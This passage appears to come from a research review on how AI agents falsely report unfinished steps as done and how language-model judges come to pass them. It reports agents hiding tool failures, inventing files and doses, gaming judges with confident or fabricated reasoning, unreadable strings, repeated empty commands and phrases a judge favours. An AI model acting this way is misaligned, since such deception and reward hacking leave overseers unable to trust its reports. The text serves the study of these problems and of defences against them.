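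Five judges read about 300 tau2-bench runs under five prompts. Some prompts hid the closing message or all of the agent's words, while others supplied a checklist or asked the judge to go through the run turn by turn. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message hidden. Giving Sonnet the full task specification, including the expected actions, produced only 0.63.

Advani concludes that the judges relied on confident closing language. They gave failed runs failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge has good reason to be surer that an agent failed when the agent admits it. Hiding the closing message provides better evidence, since it improved four of the five judges, though usually only slightly.

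On AppWorld, the best AUROC was 0.54. The judges saw the list of calls the agent made and, in some conditions, the task as well. They judged longer lists to be more complete, whether or not any call had changed the state. But this test set contained only false successes and honest failures, so it doesn't measure whether a judge can tell false claims of success from true ones.

Much simpler programs did better than the judges. Advani trained classifiers on how often words and pairs of words appeared in the closing message. On tau2-bench tasks that were absent from the training data, a classifier built from decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83. Since the labels also came from closing messages, it might only have learned the phrases used to assign them. To test this, Advani trained it on everything except the closing message, and AUROC on a random split fell only from 0.934 to 0.924. The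 classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they were trained on runs with known outcomes. They also transferred poorly between the airline and retail domains, where AUROC fell to 0.69 or less, though adding 100 labelled examples per class from the new domain raised the best result to 0.83.

When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The judge's flags were correct more often, 58% of the time compared with 50% for the classifier, because false successes were more common in its test set. The published rates imply that they were almost half of the judge's runs and only 7% of the classifier's. If the judge had the same error rates on a test set with 7% false successes, only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

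The AppWorld classifier used the sequence of calls and reached 0.95. It too separated false successes from honest failures, which the status field already distinguishes. The 0.83 is therefore more relevant to monitoring.

### What agents report when a step is impossible

Advani's failures include many in which the agent may have believed it had succeeded. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, reduced this uncertainty by making the requested work impossible and recording what the agents reported. They define upward deception as

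Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the record of what it did. In other words, the report looks more successful than the run was. They gave 200 tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates describe models from 2025 and earlier.

| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without disclosing this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
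| The file lacks the needed information | Answers without disclosing this | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without disclosing this | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

The first three obstacles concern the answer to a whole task. The two download obstacles are closer to subgoal checking, because downloading the file is one step and the agent then has another, such as analysing it. But Guo and colleagues measured disclosure in the final report, not in a flag after the step. They also counted silence about a failed download, which isn't always the same as claiming it worked. GPT-5 judged the reports and was also one of the models tested.

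Some agents wrote the missing file themselves without disclosing that they had made it up. This happened in 22.3% of the tasks without a download tool and 45.0% of those where the file didn't exist. In the invoice task, the equivalent would be an executor that can't reach the database and fills report.csv with 412 invented rows. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but when the requested file didn't exist, it always labelled them as synthetic, so its rate for those tasks was zero.

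Agents left failed steps unreported more often when they had more work to do. When Guo and colleagues removed the second assignment for three models, the share of runs that left the failed download unreported fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 90% to 76% for Kimi K2, and from 62.5% to 60% for GLM-4.5. The share of runs with an invented file stayed the same or rose slightly. The drop in unreported failures is the most direct evidence here that an agent may leave out a failed step because another step follows, although two of the three effects are modest and the third is very small.

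The required answer format mattered more. Many tasks asked for a multiple-choice option or a fixed data structure, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When the format requirement was removed, undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM. A True or False flag leaves even less room. An executor whose tool has broken can only write False and keep trying, or write True and move on, unless the design gives it another way to report the problem.

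In the 2026 conference version of their work, Guo and colleagues tested a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With it, undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file-reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. When the file didn't exist, undisclosed failures fell from 82.5% to 50%, and invented files fell from 62.5% to 27.5%.

### Why executors report unfinished steps as done

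Habit probably explains a good part of the false reports. Models learn to end a task with a helpful and complete answer, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this tendency persists when a tool fails, because the error appears only as a short message that the model can treat as minor. Advani describes Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoning about why an action should have worked, then announcing success without checking the state. The AppWorld designs that never wrote "fail" also fit this explanation. But a habit of confident phrasing can't explain the invented files, because writing a fake report takes extra work.

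Lost context matters most in long coding projects, where an agent starting a new session can't tell what an earlier one left untested. Agents may also rush as their context fills up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early when it sensed its context limit approaching, and cites this as an example of a weakness that can disappear in later models. Lost context is a poor explanation for why agents claimed success after about 23 calls on easy AppWorld tasks, or why, in some runs Guo and colleagues observed, the agent recorded that it had found nothing and then gave a specific answer.

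Blocked tools explain why a step fails, but not why the executor reports it as done. When file reading was broken, giving agents a tool for reporting failures had a large effect, which suggests that many agents will disclose a problem if they have an obvious way to do so. Agents trying to hide the failure would have had little reason to use the tool.

In a smaller group of cases, best described as concealment, the agent recognised the failure and then hid it. One agent couldn't find a drug dose, wrote "Dose found: None" in its log and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Explicit instructions to avoid guessing and report problems reduced undisclosed failures from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83% to 50% for Kimi and from 78% to 30% for GLM. Incentives can make the behaviour more common. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, found higher rates of deception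 on all three of its task types when the setting encouraged it than when the setting was neutral. In one run that encouraged deception, the agent tried to obtain an immediate benefit by citing an authorisation without disclosing that it was no longer valid. A system that releases the next subgoal or gives a reward whenever the executor writes True creates a similar incentive at every step.

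## Why do language-model judges pass steps that were not done?

Developers who don't want to rely on the executor's own report often have a second language model judge whether a step was done. The judge reads a record of the step and answers yes or no. This stops the executor from moving on just by writing True, but the record shows only part of what happened, and the executor wrote some of that record.

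### What the judge of a step receives

In the web agents that Aghzal and colleagues studied, a judge runs after each subgoal. Its prompt contains the overall task, the subgoal, a simplified text version of the current page and the history of actions. Each action comes with a note of whether it succeeded and an observation of the page afterwards. In the setting with the widest choice of actions, the history also includes the executor's stated reason for each action, called its "thought". If the plan is in PDDL, the judge also receives a file listing the intended effects of each step.

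The success notes record only that a click or a search went through. An executor that clicks the wrong button still gets a success note, so the judge has to spot the mistake from the page. When the action itself fails, the judge can use the software's record of the failure. In one run, the executor tried three times to select a theme park from a menu, and the software recorded each attempt as a failure. The judge cited those failures and correctly answered no.

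The judge can't open other pages, query the website's database, or see anything the simplified page leaves out. In the invoice task, a judge like this might see the line "412 rows written" and a folder containing report.csv. It would see the rows only if the executor had displayed them, and it would not see the invoices in the database.

Aghzal and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts on subgoals by hand and agreed with 41 of them (82%). This is one of the few figures measured on intermediate steps, but the sample is small, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. They don't say whether the nine errors were false passes or wrong rejections. If all nine were false passes, 18% of checks would wrongly pass, and a plan with three subgoals would have a 45% chance of at least one false pass, assuming errors on different steps are independent. Nobody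 had trained the executor against this judge, so the errors didn't come from training it to game the judge.

A second judge decided whether the whole task had succeeded. When the executor followed human-written plans, the step judge passed every subgoal in 38.5% of plans, and the second judge passed 36.4% of tasks. These similar rates do little to show that the judges were accurate, because both were gpt-5-nano, as was the executor, and could easily have made the same mistakes.

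### When the judge reads the executor's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether judges treat an agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it did. The experiment represents a run of K steps as

T = ((o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)),

where o is what the agent observed, c is its written reasoning and a is its action. A language model rewrote the reasoning at every step and left the observations and actions unchanged, so a systematic change in the verdicts had to come from the wording.

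The researchers took 800 runs on web tasks, rewrote the agents' reasoning in five ways, and had nine models judge the results. Two of the rewrites changed only the style, making the reasoning sound more confident or more careful. The other three added misleading content by inventing progress, blaming problems on the website or redefining the task.

Invented progress had the largest effect, raising the false-positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the published figures imply a rise from about 29% to 56%, and the model reversed 42% of its correct rejections. Changes in style alone typically added 5 to 10 points. Some judges were more robust, but Claude Sonnet 4's rate still rose by 7.8 points when the reasoning blamed the website, and o4-mini's more than doubled, rising by 7.5 points.

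One task asked for a hotel package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the original run because of the wrong date. The agent's reasoning was rewritten to include claims that it had selected March 30 and that the site had confirmed it. Gemini passed this version, although the record still included the click on March 31.

In other reversed verdicts, some judges rewarded effort or intent when the task required a specific result, or treated partial work as complete because the reasoning described it as systematic. Others accepted an excuse and a substitute for the unfinished task, such as a submitted contact form. Difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of the problem. When GPT-4o received written captions instead of screenshots, invented progress still raised its false-positive rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with them.

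Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. Removing the reasoning prevents this manipulation, but lowered recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passes, by up to 13 points. Judges apparently need some of the reasoning to interpret the actions. Across the remedies, the judges with the fewest false passes also had the lowest recall, which suggests that the remedies mostly made judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from invented progress.

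The experiment measured verdicts on whole runs, and GPT-5 labeled whether some of those runs had succeeded. It also used a model instructed to mislead, so it measures the judges' false-positive rates for misleading reasoning, but not how often an executor would write such reasoning without such instructions.

A smaller test let agents write their own reasoning. Two agents built on gpt-5-mini attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to describe problems plainly, and the other was told to sound confident and play problems down. They completed almost the same share of tasks, but the judges GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. This agrees with Advani's finding that confident closing messages mislead judges, but here too the confidence came from an instruction.

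In one setting, the web judge that checks subgoals also reads the executor's "thought", so it may have the same weakness. A judge that checks a single step has fewer actions to compare with the reasoning, though, so it might catch a false claim more easily.

### Text that overwhelms the judge

Training can produce misleading text without any instruction to mislead. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps, such as email, messages and calendars. A program checks every action that changes something against a reference action. Identifiers must match exactly, but a language-model judge checks free text, such as the body of an email. The judge receives the user's task, the agent's text and the reference text, and decides whether the two texts are equivalent.

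When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to put increasingly complicated strings of code into its messages. The judge passed these messages even though they contained no useful information. The judge had the correct answer in its prompt, so missing evidence can't explain the false passes. Froger and colleagues then added a style check that was the same for every task, and report that it prevented reward hacking in later experiments. It may have worked because a judge can recognise an unreadable message without working out what it means. They don't report how often the exploit succeeded before the change or how often the new check rejected honest messages.

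The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the agent changes state only by sending its final message to the user. It is therefore evidence about final answers. Applying it to subgoals is a fairly direct inference, because the same kind of judge also assesses the free text in earlier actions, such as an email the agent sends halfway through a task.

Judges can also do badly when a long record contains no exploit. Froger and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt and compared its verdicts with human labels on 450 runs. Of the runs the model passed, 47% had failed. Together with the other published figures, this implies it accepted about a third of the failed runs. When a program made the exact comparisons and the same model judged only the free text, about 1% of the passes were wrong. Some of that improvement came from the program's comparisons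 rather than from better judgement by the model.

### Repeating a command to look busy

A judge can also be misled when the requirement describes an activity instead of its result. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair software and work at a command line. They divided each run into stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and verifying the fix. Programs check each stage's requirements where they can, and a language-model judge decides the rest.

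Suppose a stage requires the agent to fix a problem and retry. Wang and colleagues warn that the agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything, and the judge may take the repeated runs for repeated attempts. Their response was a set of six rules that a program applies to each step. The rules penalise:

- the third run in a row of the same command
- a repeat of a command within a stage when the agent has changed nothing
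- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last one that contain no action.

The rules can only subtract reward. If obeying them earned something, the agent could collect that reward by taking many harmless steps. Let α be 1 if the whole run succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let β be 1 if the stage passes and −1 if it doesn't. A step's reward is then

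α + 0.5β if the run succeeds, and α + 0.2β if it fails.

If the step breaks a rule, its reward becomes −1 unless it was already lower.

| Whole run | Stage verdict | Step breaks no rule | Step breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Pass | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Succeeds | Fail | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Fails | Pass | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Fails | Fail | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Training uses these values only when none of the attempts at a task succeeded or at least 75% did. Otherwise, every step gets α.

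The penalty is large in a successful run but small in a failed one. If every attempt at a task fails, an empty command in a stage that the judge passed gets −1.0, which is better than the −1.2 for an honest step in a stage that the judge rejected. The other steps in the passed stage keep their −0.8. The rules therefore discourage empty commands but leave in place the stage reward that those commands helped to earn.

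Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without the rules. The model solved 44.0% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified before training, 56.0% after training with the rules, and 49.4% after training without them. Training without the rules made repeated commands 66.8% more common than in the untrained model, while training with them almost eliminated repeated commands. The agent trained without the rules also made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with them. In a separate ablation of the planning system, the untrained model solved 44.0% of the tasks when it had a plan written for each problem and 42.4% when it did not.

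The rise in repeated commands is the most direct evidence here that training on a judge's verdicts about intermediate stages can encourage empty work. Wang and colleagues don't report how many stages the judge wrongly passed, or how common repeated commands became when they trained a model only on the final result.

The rules also misclassify some behavior. An agent that makes a pointless edit between two runs of a test breaks none of them, while an honest agent breaks one by rerunning an unreliable test to see whether it fails again.

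### Finding a fault and approving the work

Some judges can gather their own evidence. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a harness in which a planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator builds the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests each feature. The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser and tests its database.

Before each round of work, called a sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract that defines "done". The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until both accept it. In a project to build a tool for making video games, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scores the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the sprint fails if any score is below the threshold.

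In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, argued that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. It also tended to test superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its prompt, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. The engineer thinks it was lenient because language models tend to be generous towards text and code that language models wrote. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was still much easier, the engineer found, than making the generator criticise its own work.

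This is one engineer's account of checks on intermediate steps. It gives no count of false passes, and the engineer relied on their own opinion to judge whether a verdict was correct. The harness first ran on Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and had the evaluator test the application once at the end, because the newer model could do more of the work reliably without checks along the way.

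A contract makes it harder to lower the standard after the work is finished. But the generator proposes the tests, so it can leave out something difficult, and the evaluator may not notice.

### Missing evidence and leniency

The failures call for different remedies, depending on whether the judge lacked the relevant evidence or had it and passed the step anyway.

Wang and colleagues audited their stage judge and found that its errors came most often from missing evidence. The judge could read only 16,384 tokens (pieces of text), so part of a long stage was sometimes cut off. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 5,912 of the judge's verdicts and found 4.84% of them wrong, counting both false passes and wrong rejections. The researchers checked 60 of Fable's assessments and found no mistakes.

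A judge can also lack evidence because nobody ran the right test. In one task, an agent had to write text-replacement rules that generate every legal chess move. One stage was supposed to remove moves that leave the king in check, but the agent's code missed checks from knights and pawns. The judge passed the stage in all three assessments, relying on a sample position that tested neither kind of check. This was probably an honest mistake, but an agent could game a judge by testing only cases its code handles correctly.

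A later version of the model wrote a plan that left out the rule against castling out of check. The judge passed the stage that covered castling, and two of the four final tests failed because of this omission. A judge that followed the plan would have missed the omission even with more evidence about the agent's work, because the requirement was incomplete.

Leniency explains the other failures better, because the judges had the evidence they needed. The click on March 31 was in the record, the correct answer was in the *Gaia2* judge's prompt, and Anthropic's evaluator had described the faults before it approved the work. The repeated test commands are similar if the log shows that nothing changed between them. Superficial testing partly fits both causes, because the evaluator lacked evidence but could have collected it.

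In the invoice task, a judge that sees only "412 rows written" needs access to report.csv and the database. But if the judge sees that the file has 40 rows and accepts the executor's unsupported claim that the other 372 invoices were duplicates, more access won't help unless it also checks that claim.

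## Does a stronger judge reduce the gaming?

Replacing a lenient judge with a stronger model reduces gaming, at least where researchers have trained the same policy against both judges. But a stronger judge only applies the written criterion more accurately, so the policy can still game a criterion that leaves out something important.

### The same policy under two judges

At Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share that it credited:

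R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and gₖ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not.

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The four main runs paired each judge with each subject, medicine and science, and runs in the same subject differed only in the judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers during training, but its grades didn't affect the reward. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

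The experiment used single written answers, with no tools, environment or later steps. A rubric criterion resembles a subgoal in that a judge marks it as met or unmet, but the answer contains everything the judge needs to read, whereas a judge of an agent's step often lacks part of the evidence. The experiment therefore measures how well judges read, and it can't show whether a stronger judge would make up for a log that omits what happened. Wrongly marking a criterion as met also doesn't let an agent move on to the next piece of work, as wrongly marking a subgoal would in a plan.

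### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned to pass was false. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let N be 1 if the training judge credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

If the judge credits ten new criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

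| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

Overall, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. A larger policy didn't help. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

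Training with the weak judge improved the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's score for its answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from the weak judge kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell by about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

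The trend in the exploitation rate is easier to interpret than its level. If an erratic judge credits a criterion, drops it and credits it again, the criterion counts as new each time, so some of the initial 39% may be noise that the policy never learned to exploit. The rate is also a share, so it can rise because genuine gains have run out, even if wrong credits have not become more frequent.

Some of the "wrong" credits in the 15–28% under the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes, because the panel was hardly better than the judge it was checking. Measured against the labels of medical and scientific experts, the strong judge scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails, and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. The panel could also have missed bad credits, since one lenient member is enough to excuse one. The experts graded answers by GPT-4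 models that had not been trained against either judge, so these scores may not hold for models that had. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the difference between the two judges is more secure than the exact amount of gaming left under the strong one. Each setup had only one training run.

### A larger judge is not always a stronger one

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried a wider range of judges on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems at the start:

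| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's test accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within the Qwen family, each larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Across families, size was a poor predictor of how often a judge accepted wrong answers, and the rates for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended between 47% and 89%. Testing the judges before training wouldn't have reliably predicted their final rates either, because three of them started at 27% or 28% and ended up to 13 points apart. Lyu and colleagues also found that their policy exploited the more accurate of two judges more often.

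The best judge in the table prevented harm but produced no improvement. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained about 5 points when Wang rewarded it directly for correct answers, but showed no detectable gain under any of the judges. In one solution that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

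Wang's results give little support to the idea that a weak executor needs only a modest judge. The 3B judge was about six times the size of the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge was about five times the size of the 1.5B policy, yet the first pair reached the halfway mark for judge hacking after about 26 steps and the second after about 90. Wang tested only 12 combinations of policy and judge, too few to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of its lead over the policy. The policies were also very small by current standards.

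### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size. No one has counted these errors on subgoals, but each has an obvious equivalent in the invoice task:

| Error | Share of wrong credits | As a subgoal | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
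| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36% | "report.csv holds last month's invoices and gives each customer's account number" | The invoices without the account numbers |
| Treating implied content as stated | 35% | "The executor compared the file with the database" | A log that shows a database query but no comparison |
| Matching too loosely | 29% | "The rows are filtered by invoice date" | Rows filtered by payment date |

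The judge's most common mistake, a third of all cases, was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. It did this despite instructions to credit a criterion only if every part was met. Splitting such a criterion into two checks would probably work better than repeating the instruction.

Giving credit for implied content is a more serious problem when a judge checks subgoals than when it grades written answers. A reader may be able to infer a missing sentence from the rest of a medical answer, so crediting that sentence does limited damage. But if the executor never compared the file with the database, that work is still undone even if the judge infers that it happened.

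The proportions hardly changed between the two judges, between subjects or during training. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but fewer of them. That suggests an executor trained against a weak judge could use some of the same tricks on a strong one, though the researchers didn't test this. Some of the uniformity may also come from the labelling, since models wrote and sorted the descriptions.

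### When the criterion leaves something out

In the cases so far, the judge was at fault because it accepted an answer that didn't meet the criterion. An executor can also meet the criterion exactly and still leave the subgoal undone. The subgoal itself may be sensible, but whoever wrote the check left out part of what the subgoal requires.

Let G be 1 if the executor achieved the subgoal, C be 1 if the written criterion holds, and V be 1 if the judge passes the step. The chance of a false pass has two parts:

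P(V=1, G=0) = P(V=1, C=0, G=0) + P(V=1, C=1, G=0).

The first part is judge error and the second is criterion error. A more accurate judge shrinks only the first.

Suppose the criterion for the export is "report.csv has 412 rows, each with a date, a customer and an amount". Out of 100 exports that the executor didn't do, 70 contain only a header and 30 contain 412 invented rows. A weak judge passes 21 of the 70 header-only files, and a strong judge passes 3. Both pass all 30 files of invented rows, because those files meet the criterion. The strong judge therefore makes one-seventh as many errors on header-only files, but total false passes fall by only about a third, from 51 to 33. Training the executor further against the strong judge would also make invented rows more common.

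For their medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 suggest why. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to criteria about correctness or leaving things out. A policy could therefore gain a lot by adding claims and lose little if some were false. This explanation rests on correlations, since no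 one retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric.

The judges without a rubric still had instructions to score conciseness as one of five dimensions and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions probably explain some of their preference for the original model, and no human readers compared the answers. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

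In a comparison of all four runs, the strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Better judging and better criteria are therefore both worth having. Subgoal checks are likely to have the same imbalance as the rubrics, because it is easy to write "the file exists and has these columns" and much harder to list everything the executor shouldn't invent, delete or change.

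### Detecting the turning point without a panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_cond),

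where ℓ_prompt is the average log-probability per token given only the question, and ℓ_cond is the same quantity given the question and the rubric. Δ is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy is becoming more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it.

In each of the four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak judge in medicine, both peaked at step 250. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show that the policy had stopped improving. A developer can use Δ to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria the policy is gaming.

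This method may be less useful for subgoals. The original model already scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it could see the rubric, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't, and training without the rubric never raised its score above 0.38. Much of the task was evidently guessing the rubric's criteria. An executor usually sees its subgoal, so it has less to guess. The method also assumes that the policy does good work when it sees the criteria, but an executor that can read the exact check might just write a file that satisfies it.

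### Agreement on the tuning set

A judge's agreement with human labels can mislead developers, who often use it to decide whether the judge is good enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a frontier model from 2026 rated the quality of code directories from 1 to 5. After Wahi tuned the judge's prompt on 15 directories, its scores exactly matched the human engineers' on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched the reference scores on only 51.9%.

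If the judge still matched the scores for 80% of the original 15 directories, it matched just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting to the small set is the natural explanation, but the scoring may also have contributed. Engineers had scored only the original 15. Another model, which Wahi's team had adjusted to imitate the engineers, scored the rest, so part of the drop may reflect differences between the two models' scoring. An exact match is also a strict test, and the judge's average error on the full set was 0.57 points.

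Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't fix the problem. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the scores for certain defects and added verification steps, and agreement stayed between 43% and 46%. It reached 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. That gain amounts to five more directories in a single run, so the test needs repeating.

Some of the errors happened because the judge was too lenient. It gave a service that never released its memory 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert had given it 1. It also gave 4 to a library that silently discarded every error, and praised this as defensive programming.

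In a separate system for reviewing contracts and policies, a program that rewrote an agent's prompt found phrases that the judge favoured and instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's accuracy at finding defects did not change. Searching over prompts was enough to game a frontier judge, without any training of the agent's weights.

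### How judges compare on agents' steps

Several comparisons from 2026 test judges on the steps of agent runs. None involved training an agent against the judges, so they measure the judges' accuracy before an agent is under any pressure to game them.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on 8,509 steps that people had labelled as correct, neutral or harmful. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the labels. The best open model, with 30 billion parameters, matched 68.5%, and one with 3 billion matched 35.3%. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 89.1%. An error analysis of the two leading judges found that both were too ready to call a step correct, the weaker one more so. Finding the first harmful step was harder, and the best judge did it in only 65.8% of runs. Size alone predicted performance poorly here too, since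 an 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning did better than a 70-billion-parameter model from another family.

The closest test to a subgoal check comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*. They split 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, had people label which ones the agents completed, and tested three GPT-5.6 models as judges:

| Judge | Correct on completion, no reasoning | Correct on completion, maximum reasoning | Cost of judging all tasks at maximum |
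|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (cheapest) | 84.3% | 91.2% | $15 |
| Terra | 91.5% | 93.9% | $155 |
| Sol (most expensive) | 83.8% | 94.1% | $250 |

A second human scored 95.6%. With maximum reasoning, Sol was about three points more accurate than Luna but cost 16 times as much. Without reasoning, Sol was the worst of the three. Paying for more reasoning can therefore matter as much as paying for a larger model.

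The tasks have about nine subgoals each, so even at these high accuracies, 42% of tasks would contain at least one false pass or wrong rejection if Sol's errors were independent. The judge also read each whole run at once, so it could use later screenshots to decide whether an earlier subgoal was complete, whereas a judge that has to approve each subgoal before releasing the next wouldn't have those screenshots yet.

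Sol was much worse than people at noticing impossible subgoals. People marked the current subgoal as infeasible at 15.3% of steps. Sol did so at 9.7% of steps without reasoning, and this fell to 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that agents often hide failures on impossible steps, and a judge that treats those steps as possible has less reason to doubt the agent.

The information and instructions given to a judge can matter more than the choice of model. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted one fault into each of a set of correct customer-service runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and tested whether a judge flagged the faulty runs more often than the clean originals. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty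 runs. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so it had not detected the faults. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

An 8-billion-parameter judge with the step-by-step instructions flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean run. As a subgoal checker, it would almost never give a false pass, but the executor would never reach the next step. The judge came from a different model family, so its size may not explain these results.

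Even the 14-billion-parameter judge missed most of the false assurances tested. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added a promise to the final reply that nothing in the run supported. The judge had the full record and checked every step, but it flagged only 9 of them, 8 of which contained the same sentence. In the invoice task, a judge like this might notice that the executor skipped the database query but still accept a closing claim that the finance team had already approved the figures.

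## How are unit tests, file checks and state predicates passed without the work?

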